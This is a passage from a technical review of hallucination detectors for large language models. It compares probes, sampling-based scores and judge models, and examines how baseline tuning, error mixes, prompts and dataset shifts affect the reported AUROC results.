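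TRIVIA+ contains 3,224 answers by three LLMs to questions from five datasets, each answer labelled by up to six people. Its source documents average 9,300 characters, seven times as long as those for RAGTruth's questions. The annotators found unsupported or contradictory statements in 35 per cent of the answers. These labels are far from certain, because individual annotators were right only about 77 per cent of the time after training and their agreement was moderate (Fleiss' kappa 0.46).

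Chen and colleagues looked for likely hallucinations by keeping questions on which a commercial LLM's answer had a ROUGE score below 0.1. A correct 20-word answer that contains a one-word reference also scores below 0.1, so the filter keeps wordy correct answers along with wrong ones. The filter doesn't seem to have made detection much easier or harder, since AUROC differed by at most 0.05 between answers with different ROUGE scores.

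On TRIVIA+, the judge had the highest F1, 0.69, compared with 0.52 for marking every answer as a hallucination. SelfCheckGPT had the highest AUROC, but a high AUROC is harder for the judge to reach because its yes-or-no answers leave many ties. All detectors did worse with long documents. The judge's F1 fell from 0.71 on documents under 1,000 characters to 0.62 on those over 5,000, and the fine-tuned model's fell from 0.73 to 0.50. ReDeEP could not process 14 to 22 per cent of the answers because their documents were too long, so its TRIVIA+ scores are based on an easier set of answers than the other detectors' scores.

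## Comparison with simple and properly tuned baselines

Every detector has settings, such as which layer a probe reads, how strongly its weights are limited, where the cut-off between right and wrong lies, or how the prompt for a judge model is worded. Careful researchers choose these settings using validation data, which are labelled answers kept apart from the test set. If they tune their own detector this way but run the baselines at default settings, the reported advantage includes the gain from tuning.

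### What default settings can cost

The clearest numbers concern a setting that few readers would notice. Logistic regression, the usual linear probe, gives each dimension of the hidden state a weight. A hidden state has thousands of dimensions, so the probe can memorise its training answers unless a penalty keeps the weights small. Training minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_i \ell_i$$

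where $w$ is the list of weights and $\ell_i$ is the probe's error on training answer $i$. A smaller $C$ means a stronger penalty, and the usual default is 1.

Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, trained probes on 15,090 labelled RAGTruth responses. A separate "observer" model reads each finished response, so the detector needs no access to the model that wrote it. Their method also compresses the observer's hidden state to 512 numbers before the logistic regression. With $C$ at its default, the compression seems to help a great deal:

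| Observer | Plain probe | With compression | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.851 | 0.879 | 0.028 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.810 | 0.884 | 0.074 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.801 | 0.894 | 0.093 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.786 | 0.888 | 0.102 |

Rathmayr and colleagues then tuned the plain probe by choosing among 11 values of $C$ using only the training data. Its score rose to between 0.886 and 0.900, which was 0.006 to 0.010 higher than the compressed probe's on every observer. The compression had only been regularizing the probe, as a tuned penalty does, so the gain in the last column is not the benefit of a new method. The researchers kept the compression because it needs no search, and they say openly that the compressed probe isn't the better one.

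The default is commonly used. *EnsemHalDet* (2026), a detector for models that process images as well as text, sets $C$ to 1 for every probe, whether the probe reads one attention head or a whole hidden state. Using one value for all of them may be unfair, because probes with longer inputs memorise more easily, and a penalty that suits a single head may be too weak for a hidden state.

Several handicaps can add up. Lee and colleagues compared their LayerMix, which averages the predictions of probes on five layers, with ordinary linear probes on three instruction-tuned models. LayerMix scored 0.960. Its lead depends on how well the ordinary probe is set up:

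| Ordinary linear probe | AUROC | LayerMix's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer, $C = 1$ | 0.889 | 0.071 |
| Last layer, $C = 0.001$ | 0.921 | 0.039 |
| Best layer, $C = 0.001$ | 0.957 | 0.003 |

They list the last-layer probe as the semantic entropy probe. Their paired answers include no samples from which to compute semantic entropy, so the probe is probably a plain one trained on correctness. Nearly all of the 0.039 lead, which they describe as a clear advantage, disappears when the plain probe uses a better layer. The last row slightly overstates the plain probe's performance, because the best layer was picked in hindsight, but the plain probe might also do better with a value of $C$ other than 0.001, which is the value LayerMix uses. These findings apply only to paired answers.

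When Rathmayr and colleagues asked the 3B observer directly whether a response contained anything unsupported, its AUROC was 0.661 and its F1 at a cut-off of 0.5 was 0.239. Since 34.9 per cent of the responses were hallucinated, flagging every response would have given an F1 of 0.52. The low F1 mostly reflects a badly placed cut-off, which does not affect AUROC. The prompt was also untuned, and with it the Llama observer had an AUROC of 0.418, worse than guessing. Rathmayr and colleagues report that detecting hallucinations from a model's hidden states beats asking the same model by at least 0.166, but they acknowledge that a better prompt could narrow the gap.

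Studies in other areas of machine learning had found similar results earlier. In 2017, Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom tuned the LSTM, then a standard design for language models, as carefully as newer models and found that it outperformed them. In 2019, Maurizio Ferrari Dacrema, Paolo Cremonesi and Dietmar Jannach examined 18 neural recommender systems. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort, and simple methods often outperformed six of the seven. In 2020, Kevin Musgrave, Serge Belongie and Ser-Nam Lim re-ran methods for metric learning, which trains models to place similar items close together, and found that years of reported gains amounted to marginal improvements at best.

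### Linear probes against more elaborate ones

A small neural network adds almost nothing to a linear probe when both read the same layer. The difference was at most 0.002 in the nine combinations of model and dataset that Lee and colleagues tested, and at most 0.010 in the twelve in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026). SAPLMA is also a small neural network, but it scored 0.919 while logistic regression scored 0.952. This gap more likely comes from SAPLMA's layer or training settings, because Lee and colleagues' own small network tied with logistic regression. They attribute the gap to neural networks adding little to linear probes, which would explain a tie but not a lower score.

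*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* reports that probes beat the best sampling detector in every case, by at least 0.367 AUROC and by a median of 0.453. Because AUROC can't exceed 1, the best sampling detector must have scored 0.55 or less in about half the cases, which is close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Semantic entropy, which is also a sampling detector, averaged 0.71 and 0.76 on two models in the re-run by Janiak and colleagues. The gap can't count in favour of probes until the low baseline scores are explained.

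#### DRIFT without its special features

Hussain and Kantarcioglu designed DRIFT to use changes in hidden states between layers. It averages the hidden states at each of four layers. For each of the six pairs of layers, it subtracts one average from the other and computes their cosine similarity and distance. A logistic regression takes the resulting 49,164 numbers as input. To test whether the subtraction matters, they also trained a logistic regression on the concatenated averages.

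Across twelve models, this simpler version averaged 0.718 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.669 for DRIFT, and scored higher on every model. On HaluBench, it averaged 0.883 and DRIFT averaged 0.879. The simpler version also took less than half the time per prompt.

Some algebra shows why the subtraction had little to offer. A linear probe that sees two hidden states $h_a$ and $h_b$ can give them opposite weights:

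$$w\cdot h_b - w\cdot h_a = w\cdot(h_b - h_a)$$

It can therefore use any informative difference, while a probe that sees only the differences loses whatever the layers have in common. The six differences are also partly redundant, because any three that link all four layers determine the rest. The comparison is imperfect because the simpler version uses three layers instead of four, but that should, if anything, put the simpler version at a disadvantage.

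#### Random neurons

In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) put medical questions to three medical models and one general model, and trained probes on the neurons of a single layer. Some probes used the neurons that individually best separated right answers from wrong ones, and others used neurons drawn at random. Selecting the neurons improved probes that used fewer than about 50, but made little difference to those that used about 300 or more.

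| Answering model | Selected neurons | 500 random neurons | Full layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.808 | 0.807 | 0.769 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.796 | 0.789 | 0.782 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.739 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.815 |

Comparison with random neurons shows that the selection contributed at most 0.007. Without that comparison, a team would have reported the selected neurons' advantage of 0.014 to 0.048 over the full layer and might have credited it to the selection. Random neurons can't hold more information than the layer they come from, so the full-layer probe probably did worse because it was memorising its training answers. A stronger penalty might close the gap, as it did for Rathmayr and colleagues.

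However, in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026), a transformer that works across layers scored 0.85 in cross-validation, while a small neural-network probe scored 0.76. Both were trained on a judge model's labels. Scores varied by only about 0.01 between parts of the data, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Poor tuning of the baseline probe could still explain it, because the default penalty alone lowered the score of one plain probe in *Grounding Probes* by about as much.

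### ReDeEP's dependence on its settings

Many detectors that need no training still have settings to choose. ReDeEP's token-level score for a response is an average over its tokens of

$$\sum_{l\in F}\alpha P_l \;-\sum_{(l,h)\in A}\beta E_{l,h}$$

where $P_l$ measures how much layer $l$ adds from what the model learned in training, and $E_{l,h}$ measures how much attention head $h$ in layer $l$ draws on the supplied text. Its users must choose the layers $F$, the heads $A$ and the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

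Dubanowska and colleagues compared it with logistic regression on the three RAGTruth tasks separately, which removes the advantage of recognising the task:

| Task | ReDeEP, LLaMA-2 7B | Logistic regression, LLaMA-2 7B | ReDeEP, Llama-3 8B | Logistic regression, Llama-3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-to-text | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Questions | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Summaries | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

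The probe performs best on all three tasks with the older model and on one of three with the newer. It had the advantage of training on labelled responses and is reported here at its best layer, but it was apparently put at a disadvantage by having its AUROC calculated from yes-or-no verdicts. On Llama-3 8B, its AUROC matches the recall printed beside it on every task, which happens when AUROC is calculated this way and recall is averaged over right and wrong answers. If so, the 0.50 on data-to-text writing means only that the probe flagged every response, and does not measure how well its underlying scores rank them. The probe's pooled result on that model, 0.70 against ReDeEP's 0.75, is also doubtful, because its row of figures for SQuAD, a different dataset, is the same to within 0.0001.

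Tuning affected ReDeEP most clearly on Dolly, where its score with Llama-3 8B fell from 0.62 to 0.50 when its settings came from RAGTruth instead of Dolly. Using Dolly settings on RAGTruth lowered the same model's score much less, from 0.75 to 0.72.

In its original comparison, *ReDeEP* (2024) reported a score of 0.67 on Dolly for its token-level version with the same model, compared with 0.50 for SAPLMA and 0.52 for the semantic entropy probe. According to Dubanowska and colleagues, that evaluation used all of Dolly as the test set. That left no Dolly answers for training, so the probes presumably learned from other data, while ReDeEP had settings specific to Dolly. When ReDeEP also used settings from another dataset, it did no better than the probes.

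Dubanowska and colleagues also trained logistic regression on part of Dolly itself. It scored 0.81 on LLaMA-2 7B, compared with 0.57 for ReDeEP. However, the published precision and recall are consistent with a test portion containing only nine hallucinated answers, which is too few to rank the methods reliably.

*ReDeEP* reports identical scores on LLaMA-2 7B and LLaMA-2 13B for each of four baselines (perplexity, length-normalised entropy, SelfCheckGPT and Energy) on both datasets. The two models wrote different responses, so this looks like a copying error. If so, ReDeEP's lead of about 0.31 over perplexity on the 13B model's RAGTruth responses is measured against a perplexity score from another model.

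### Counting samples, model calls and labels

A fair comparison also accounts for how much computation each detector needs. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) groups detectors by the number of times the answering model must run: once for perplexity, twice for P(True), and once per sample for semantic entropy, EigenScore, SAR and SelfCheckGPT. A detector that needs more runs should beat the best one that needs fewer. *HalluScan* (2026) includes three baselines that can't test this: random scores, a rule that flags everything, and a rule that always gives the more common verdict. All three have an expected AUROC of 0.50, so beating them shows only that a detector does better than chance.

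#### One token against ten samples

Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, tested a score that needs only one answer. They take the first token that carries content, skipping openings such as "Answer:", and compute

$$\phi = 1 - \frac{H}{\log K}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the probabilities of the $K = 100$ likeliest tokens at that point. If one token has a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, $H$ is 0.33 and the confidence $\phi$ is 0.93. With four tokens at 0.25 each, $\phi$ falls to 0.70.

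The comparison used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and 1,000 questions from each of two trivia-style datasets. First-token confidence scored 0.820 on average. Semantic agreement, the share of answers that mean the same as the one under test, scored 0.793. Semantic agreement requires ten extra answers and a second model to compare them, so first-token confidence needs only about an eleventh as much generation.

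First-token confidence beat the sampling-based score in all six combinations of model and dataset, significantly in three, though Gabriel and Wang sensibly claim only that it matches it. Combining the two scores raised AUROC by 0.021 on average, which they call marginal, although it is not much smaller than first-token confidence's 0.027 lead. They did not test perplexity or semantic entropy itself. The result applies to short answers, where the first token often determines which name or date follows. The first token of a long response may reveal very little.

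Sampling may be worth the extra computation on harder tasks. Li and colleagues report that one version of SelfCheckGPT scored 0.74 on theorem questions with Llama-3.2-3B, while perplexity scored 0.51 and self-evaluation 0.58. The advantage depends on which low-compute baseline is used, though. On code with the same model, EigenScore scored 0.77, which was 0.23 higher than perplexity, but self-evaluation also scored 0.77 and takes one extra call instead of five extra answers.

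Simply asking the model is a surprisingly strong baseline. *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes* (2025) found that CCS and MIND mostly did worse than directly asking Llama-3.1-8B, although the result of asking depended on the prompt. No single low-compute score suits every purpose. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) found that no family of methods was best at both ranking answers and giving scores that work as probabilities.

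#### The price of labels

Labelled data can be the largest expense, and the best method depends on how many labels are available. Lee and colleagues found that a probe restricted to three directions in the hidden states beat full logistic regression with 200 or fewer labelled examples, but logistic regression did better with 500 or more. A paper that tests only one training size could therefore find either method better, depending on the size.

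Papers don't always report accurately whether a method uses labels. Hussain and Kantarcioglu list DRIFT-logp, a fast version of their detector, as needing no labels, but they describe it as a trained logistic classifier, which must learn from labels of some kind. Rathmayr and colleagues are more careful to report this. On responses by LLaMA-2 13B, their best system scores 0.934 and ReDeEP's published figure is 0.824, but they point out that they trained both parts of their system on RAGTruth's human labels, while ReDeEP's score was not trained on them.

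### When extra complexity earns its margin

That best system is also the best-supported case of extra complexity improving results. It takes a weighted average of the probe's score and that of LettuceDetect, a 396-million-parameter model trained to mark unsupported passages. On RAGTruth, LettuceDetect alone scored 0.864, the probe with its 14B observer scored 0.894, and the combined system scored 0.924. The combined system's lead of 0.060 over LettuceDetect has a 95 per cent bootstrap interval of 0.050 to 0.070.

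The gain holds up under the checks that shrank other gains. Both parts learned from the same labelled responses, so the combination needs no extra labels. Using the better-tuned plain probe changes the combined score by at most 0.004. Task mix doesn't explain the gain, because the combination's lead over LettuceDetect is even larger when the three separate task scores are averaged (0.901 versus 0.833). Rathmayr and colleagues chose the weighting and the observer using the test set, on which they had scored about 944 configurations. They estimate that this selection inflated the AUROC by about 0.002.

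The improvement is smaller for yes-or-no decisions. With equal weights, which need no tuning, F1 at the default cut-off rises only from 0.792 to 0.804. The full combination takes at least 198 milliseconds per response and needs two processors to run that fast, while LettuceDetect takes 81 milliseconds. A 3B observer reaches an AUROC of 0.915 with little extra delay, so most of the AUROC gain doesn't require the larger model. Averaging any two reasonable detectors often helps, so a harder test would compare this pair with a pair of span detectors or a pair of probes that use the same amount of compute.

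## New models, prompts and subject matter

A detector that beats well-tuned baselines in one test may not beat them with other answering models, prompts or datasets. Transfer is a detector's performance under conditions other than those used to train or tune it. Published results on transfer range from near-total failure to almost no loss, and much of the disagreement arises because teams changed different conditions.

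### A new answering model

Li and colleagues trained a separate semantic entropy probe for each of four answering models. The probes' average AUROC on question answering ranged from 0.65 on Qwen3-8B to 0.81 on Llama-3.1-8B. This gap of 0.16 between models is the largest among the paper's 17 entries, but six others had gaps of at least 0.09.

The answering model may not be the main reason the entropy probe's score changed so much. SAPLMA, which also learned from correctness labels on the same answers, matched the entropy probe at 0.81 on Llama-3.1-8B and stayed at 0.81 on Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B's hidden states therefore contained information about correctness that the entropy probe failed to pick up, perhaps because of its layer or training settings.

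All seven detectors that rely on sampled answers scored higher on both Llama models than on either Qwen model, while self-evaluation did better on both Qwen models. One possible cause is that some models give the same wrong answer in every sample more often than others do.

#### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

*The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A et al., 2026) sampled three answers to each question from each of four models. Two of the models, LLaDA and Dream, are diffusion models, which fill in masked text over many steps instead of writing from left to right. The paper counted a question as an error if none of the three samples contained the reference answer. It called the error a Ghost error if at least two samples agreed, and a Flickering error if all three differed.

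A detector based on disagreement between samples should catch the varying errors and miss the repeated ones. AUROC averages over pairs of one wrong and one right answer, and each pair contains either a repeated or a varying error. The overall score is therefore exactly a weighted average:

$$\text{AUROC} = w\,A_{\text{repeated}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{varying}}$$

Here $w$ is the share of errors that are repeated. The table applies the formula to the published figures for TriviaQA:

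| Answering model | Repeated errors | AUROC, repeated | AUROC, varying | AUROC, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | 77.4% | 0.506 | 0.963 | 0.609 |
| Dream 7B | 30.3% | 0.511 | 0.881 | 0.769 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.9% | 0.515 | 0.948 | 0.615 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.5% | 0.546 | 0.927 | 0.674 |

The detector scores 0.16 higher overall on Dream than on LLaDA because the two models make different mixes of errors. It is no better at catching Dream's repeated errors and is worse at catching its varying ones. The detector would score 0.825 on LLaDA if LLaDA had Dream's mix of errors, and 0.595 on Dream if Dream had LLaDA's mix.

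Comparing the models' accuracy wouldn't reveal this difference. LLaDA and Dream were both right or both wrong on 90 per cent of the 600 questions that both answered. But on 181 of the 347 questions that both got wrong, LLaDA repeated its error while Dream's errors varied. The reverse was true on only 17. For example, when asked for Charles Dickens's last, unfinished novel (*The Mystery of Edwin Drood*), LLaDA answered *Bleak House* three times, while Dream gave three different wrong titles.

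The mix doesn't explain every difference between models. On HotpotQA, the same calculation gives 0.648 for Qwen and 0.566 for Llama, although their shares of repeated errors are close, at 59.7 and 62.5 per cent. If Qwen had Llama's mix, its score would fall by only 0.012, so most of the gap comes from how well the detector works within each group.

#### How far to trust the split

Darshan and colleagues point out that the very low scores on repeated errors partly result from the experiment's design. They used agreement between samples both to define the groups and to score the answers, and the two measures correlate almost perfectly. The labelling rule probably adds to the effect, because it counts a question with one right sample and two different wrong ones as right. Some "right" questions therefore have a lot of disagreement, which makes repeated errors look safe by comparison.

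They therefore kept the groups fixed and scored the answers in other ways. When they measured how much the full responses differed in wording, varying errors were still easier to detect, by 0.13 to 0.29 across all 12 combinations of model and dataset. A stricter test used 18 samples per question from LLaDA, nine to assign the groups and nine to score the answers. With the wording measure, the gap was 0.31 on TriviaQA, 0.14 on HotpotQA and 0.07 on PopQA, a set of questions about people and things of varying fame. With only 50 questions per dataset, the PopQA figure is weak evidence of any gap.

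The size of the repeated group also depends on how the authors decide whether two answers are the same. When they required each answer to imply the other, LLaDA's share on TriviaQA fell from 77 to 44 per cent. They write that the order of the models stayed the same, but on PopQA Llama moved well ahead of LLaDA, with 56 per cent against 20. Dream had the smallest share throughout.

Repeated errors can be detected to some degree. A classifier given only a record of how a single LLaDA or Dream answer formed during generation scored between 0.60 and 0.79 on them. A team that changes the answering model could report repeated and other errors separately, which would show whether the detector's performance or the mix of errors had changed.

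### A new prompt or temperature

Janiak and colleagues ran their six detectors with two prompts. Both asked for the briefest possible answer, and one also included five examples with answers of one or two words. The table gives AUROC averaged over three datasets, using the judge's labels. LogDet, a method related to EigenScore, uses the hidden states of a single answer.

| Detector | Llama, no examples | Llama, five examples | Mistral, no examples | Mistral, five examples |
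|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.760 | 0.773 | 0.712 | 0.732 |
| Perplexity | 0.725 | 0.784 | 0.570 | 0.635 |
| EigenScore | 0.686 | 0.746 | 0.656 | 0.694 |
| Effective rank | 0.638 | 0.678 | 0.611 | 0.697 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.617 | 0.759 | 0.633 | 0.659 |
| LogDet | 0.520 | 0.648 | 0.544 | 0.641 |

Every score rose when examples were added to the prompt, but by very different amounts. Semantic entropy gained at most 0.02, while length-normalised entropy gained 0.14 on Llama and moved from fifth place to third. A paper that used only the prompt without examples could report that semantic entropy beats length-normalised entropy by 0.14 on Llama, but the lead is 0.014 with the examples.

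The examples also changed what the models wrote, so the higher scores don't necessarily mean that the detectors became better at finding false statements. On NQ-Open, Llama's refusals rose from 139 to 692 out of 3,610 answers, even though none of the five examples shows a refusal, and its accuracy fell from 43.2 to 29.2 per cent. The study counts refusals as errors, and their share of all errors grew from about 7 to 27 per cent.

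Here too, the overall AUROC is a weighted average of the AUROCs for each type of error. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.95 on refusals and 0.70 on other errors. Its overall score would rise from 0.72 to 0.77 just because there are more refusals. Perplexity's actual gain on this dataset was 0.067. The score of a detector based on disagreement could fall instead if a model refuses in the same way every time, and semantic entropy's did fall slightly, from 0.742 to 0.730. But it rose on SQuAD, where refusals also doubled, so refusals can't be the whole explanation. Scores that exclude refusals would show how much they matter.

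The prompt also affects the labels. With examples in the prompt, Mistral's answers to NQ-Open questions became more like the reference answers, and its accuracy rose from 7.8 to 20.9 per cent under ROUGE but fell from 39.0 to 35.8 per cent under the judge. On Llama, effective rank came first of the six detectors under ROUGE without examples and fifth with them.

#### What temperature does to sampled answers

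Temperature changes how often a model repeats itself. At temperature $T$, a choice with probability $p_i$ at temperature 1 gets the new probability

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose a model has five possible answers to a question, all wrong, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. At temperature 1, three samples will all differ 24 per cent of the time. At temperature 0.5, the first answer's probability rises to 0.9 and three samples will all differ only 2 per cent of the time. The same error would then almost always count as repeated. (This treats each answer as one choice, whereas a real model applies the formula to every token.)

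A higher temperature also makes right answers vary more, so it doesn't automatically help a detector. The best temperature depends on whether disagreement grows faster for wrong answers or for right ones, which can differ between models. Li and colleagues and Janiak and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, while Darshan and colleagues used 0.8 for the two ordinary models. For the diffusion models, they used the models' own samplers, which have no temperature setting.

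### From one dataset to another

Dubanowska and colleagues trained or tuned five detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, using LLaMA-2 7B. The detectors scored between 0.70 and 0.80 on RAGTruth but only between 0.48 and 0.55 on SQuAD.

The fall is smaller than it looks, because the mix of tasks in RAGTruth inflates the pooled scores. SAPLMA's AUROC was 0.75 for the three tasks together but only 0.55 to 0.60 for each one, so its 0.55 on SQuAD is at most a small drop. Logistic regression fell further, from 0.64–0.69 on the separate tasks to 0.51. However, its AUROC again seems to have been calculated from yes-or-no verdicts, and its F1 suggests that nearly all the SQuAD answers got the same verdict. The probe may have stopped detecting hallucinations, or it may still have ranked the answers fairly well but used a badly placed cut-off.

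Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained their DRIFT probe on each of six datasets and tested it on all six. Its average AUROC was 0.50 on the other datasets and only 0.56 on the dataset it was trained on. These same-dataset scores are much lower than those in their main results. On HaluEval, for example, DRIFT scores 0.64 in this test and 0.96 in the main results. The probes trained on TruthfulQA and HaluBench also score within 0.001 of each other on four of the six test sets, which is hard to explain for probes with different training data.

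The best transfer in the table, 0.73 from HaluEval to HaluBench, is between two datasets that share material. Some scores are well below 0.5. A probe trained on RAGTruth scored 0.31 on HaluBench, so it ranked right answers as more suspicious than wrong ones. A score this far below 0.5 means the probe responded to something related to the labels, but in the wrong direction.

#### Directions that point different ways

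A simple geometric model covers both kinds of failure. A linear probe scores answers along one direction in the hidden states. Suppose right and wrong answers form two round clouds of equal spread, and the best direction for a new task would give an AUROC of $A$. A probe whose direction is at an angle $\theta$ to the best one then scores

$$\Phi\big(\cos\theta \cdot \Phi^{-1}(A)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $A = 0.80$, the score is 0.66 at 60 degrees, 0.50 at 90 degrees and 0.34 at 120 degrees. The probe that scored 0.31 on HaluBench would be at about 126 degrees to the best direction, taking HaluBench's same-dataset score of 0.80 as $A$.

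Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, report that linear classifiers trained on different tasks have little in common and fail to transfer. When they used a penalty that sets most weights to zero, the classifiers relied on almost entirely different parts of the hidden states. This lack of overlap is weaker evidence than the failed transfer, because the hallucination-neuron re-run found that such a penalty picks a few neurons from large groups that carry much the same information. Combining several classifiers didn't solve the transfer problem, probably because the hidden states for different tasks form separate clusters.

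A master's thesis by Preiß (2025), *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs*, found that newly designed probes worked on the benchmark they were trained on but did not generalise to others. One design performed consistently across eight LLMs, so a detector can work across models and still fail on new data. Training on two benchmarks in succession helped only in some cases.

#### The negation test

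Levinstein and Herrmann tested the SAPLMA probe on negated sentences in 2024. According to Dubanowska and colleagues, this small change reduced the probe's accuracy to chance. Levinstein and Herrmann suggested that the probe might have learned to recognise sentences that are both true and free of negation.

Such a probe would make no mistakes on a dataset of plain statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Rome is the capital of France". But it would label every sentence containing "not" as false, including the true sentence "Rome is not the capital of France". If half of the negated sentences are true, its accuracy on them would be 50 per cent. CCS has a similar problem, because the presence of "not" separates a statement from its negation as consistently as truth does.

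Few answers to trivia questions contain a negation, so a probe with this flaw could still be useful there. But the test rules out explaining a high score by saying that the probe has found a general representation of truth. Such a representation could still exist, since a probe trained on sentences with and without negation might learn something different.

### Where transfer succeeded

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, first reproduced the usual drop in accuracy on new datasets. A logistic regression probe trained only on TruthfulQA was right 82 per cent of the time on that dataset and 54 per cent on eight others, where guessing gives 50. When they trained the probe on 41 datasets from 14 types of task, its accuracy on the same eight, which belong to three other types, rose to 69 per cent. A second probe, which uses the difference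 between the average hidden states of right and wrong answers, reached 70 per cent.

The probes did about as well with ten examples from each dataset, or 410 in total, as with up to 800 from each, so more data isn't the reason for the improvement. Accuracy generally rose with the number of task types.

The advantage over baselines is less consistent. The better probe beat self-evaluation by 6 points when LLaMA-2 7B was the answering model, but by only 1 point with the 13B version, because self-evaluation improved from 65 to 73 per cent.

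Liu and colleagues also used constructed wrong answers. Some were wrong options from multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4 wrote many of the others, in both the training and test tasks. A probe could therefore learn GPT-4's style on one task and use it on another. The result also may not extend to a model's own mistakes. In the LayerMix study, a direction found in the same way from paired answers scored 0.477 on the model's own answers.

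#### Probes for names, dates and citations

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, used mistakes that models made naturally. They asked five models for long, detailed answers and had Claude 4 Sonnet check each name, date, place and citation by web search. They trained linear probes on about 25,000 labelled responses, including some short trivia answers. In another version, they also trained small added components (LoRA) that slightly adjust the model's weights.

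They also tested the probes on medical questions and on MATH, two datasets that they had kept out of training:

| Detector | Medical, Llama-3.1-8B | Medical, Llama-3.3-70B | MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | MATH, Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.654 | 0.604 | 0.852 | 0.793 |
| Linear probe | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.845 | 0.864 |
| LoRA probe | 0.896 | 0.906 | 0.885 | 0.875 |

The linear probe's medical scores are as high as its scores on test questions like those used in training (0.854 and 0.867). However, medicine wasn't an entirely new subject, because the training prompts included related topics such as viral DNA replication. Claude labelled the training answers and the medical answers, so the probe may have learned some patterns in Claude's labelling as well as the signs of error. Claude's labels matched a human's on 84 per cent of 50 checked items. In a test with planted errors,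 Claude found 81 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 16 per cent of the unchanged items.

Shared labelling habits are a less likely explanation for the results on MATH, a set of competition problems, because the solutions contain no names or dates to check. The smaller model's linear probe did no better than semantic entropy on MATH, although the probe needs no extra samples. A solution's score is its highest token score, which tends to rise with length. If each token had a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm, a 100-token solution would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one, and a 400-token solution about 33 per cent. Comparing the probe with solution length alone would show how much length contributes to the probe's results.

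Obeso and colleagues also report transfer between models, meaning that the probe stays attached to its own model while that model reads text written by another. In most cases, the AUROC was within 0.02 to 0.04 of the score on text the probe's own model had written, so the probe can't depend mainly on the writing model's uncertainty as it wrote. This result also makes it less likely that SAPLMA scored 0.46 on RAGTruth simply because it was tested on other models' text, although errors about a source document may behave differently from errors about the world.

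The length of the training answers mattered more than which model wrote them. Probes trained on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers, and adding more short examples didn't close the gap. On short answers, probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 below those trained on short ones.

#### SpikeScore

Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, keep a probe trained on one dataset but use its output differently. After the model answers a question, a series of prompts continues the conversation until there are 20 answers. SAPLMA scores each one, and SpikeScore is the sharpest jump in the sequence:

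$$\max_k \left| s_{k+1} - 2s_k + s_{k-1} \right|$$

The scores 0.2, 0.3, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2 give 1.2, while 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.2. The idea is that a model which starts from a false answer is more likely to contradict itself later, whatever the subject.

Deng and colleagues trained SAPLMA on each of six datasets in turn and tested it on a mixture of the other five. With Llama-3.1-8B, the average SpikeScore for conversations that began with a false answer was more than twice the average for the rest. False answers also had more variable scores, so the averages alone don't show how well SpikeScore separates the two groups. If both sets of scores followed exponential distributions, a doubled average would give an AUROC of only 0.67. Deng and colleagues report that SpikeScore beat PRISM and the ICR Probe across datasets on four models. All four authors also worked on OpenHalDet, which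 doesn't include SpikeScore, so another team still needs to test the result. The method also requires 19 extra answers for every answer it checks.

#### What differed between the failures and the successes

| Experiment | Training data | Source of wrong answers | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubanowska and colleagues | RAGTruth | LLMs' own errors | SQuAD | AUROC 0.48–0.55 |
| Hussain and Kantarcioglu | one of six datasets | mostly constructed | the other five | mean AUROC 0.50 |
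| Liu and colleagues | 41 datasets | constructed | eight datasets from new task types | 69–70% accuracy |
| Obeso and colleagues, linear probe | long and short answers by five models | LLMs' own errors | medical answers and MATH | AUROC 0.85–0.87 |
| Deng and colleagues | one of six datasets | LLMs' own errors | the other five, with follow-up answers | average score more than doubled |

Both failures involved probes trained on a single dataset, and the two most successful sets of probes were trained on much more varied data. Performance also depends on how different the new material is from the old. When Darshan and colleagues trained a detector on two of their three factual question sets and tested it on the third, its average AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.79 when it was trained and tested on the same set.

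Variety is the most plausible explanation, but only Liu and colleagues changed the number of task types without changing the method, and they used constructed wrong answers. Obeso and colleagues used natural errors but labelled individual names and dates instead of whole answers, which could also have helped. Repeating Liu and colleagues' experiment with the model's own answers would distinguish between these explanations. If ten examples per dataset are enough for natural errors too, the training set would need only a few hundred labels.

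## Detecting errors in reasoning and code

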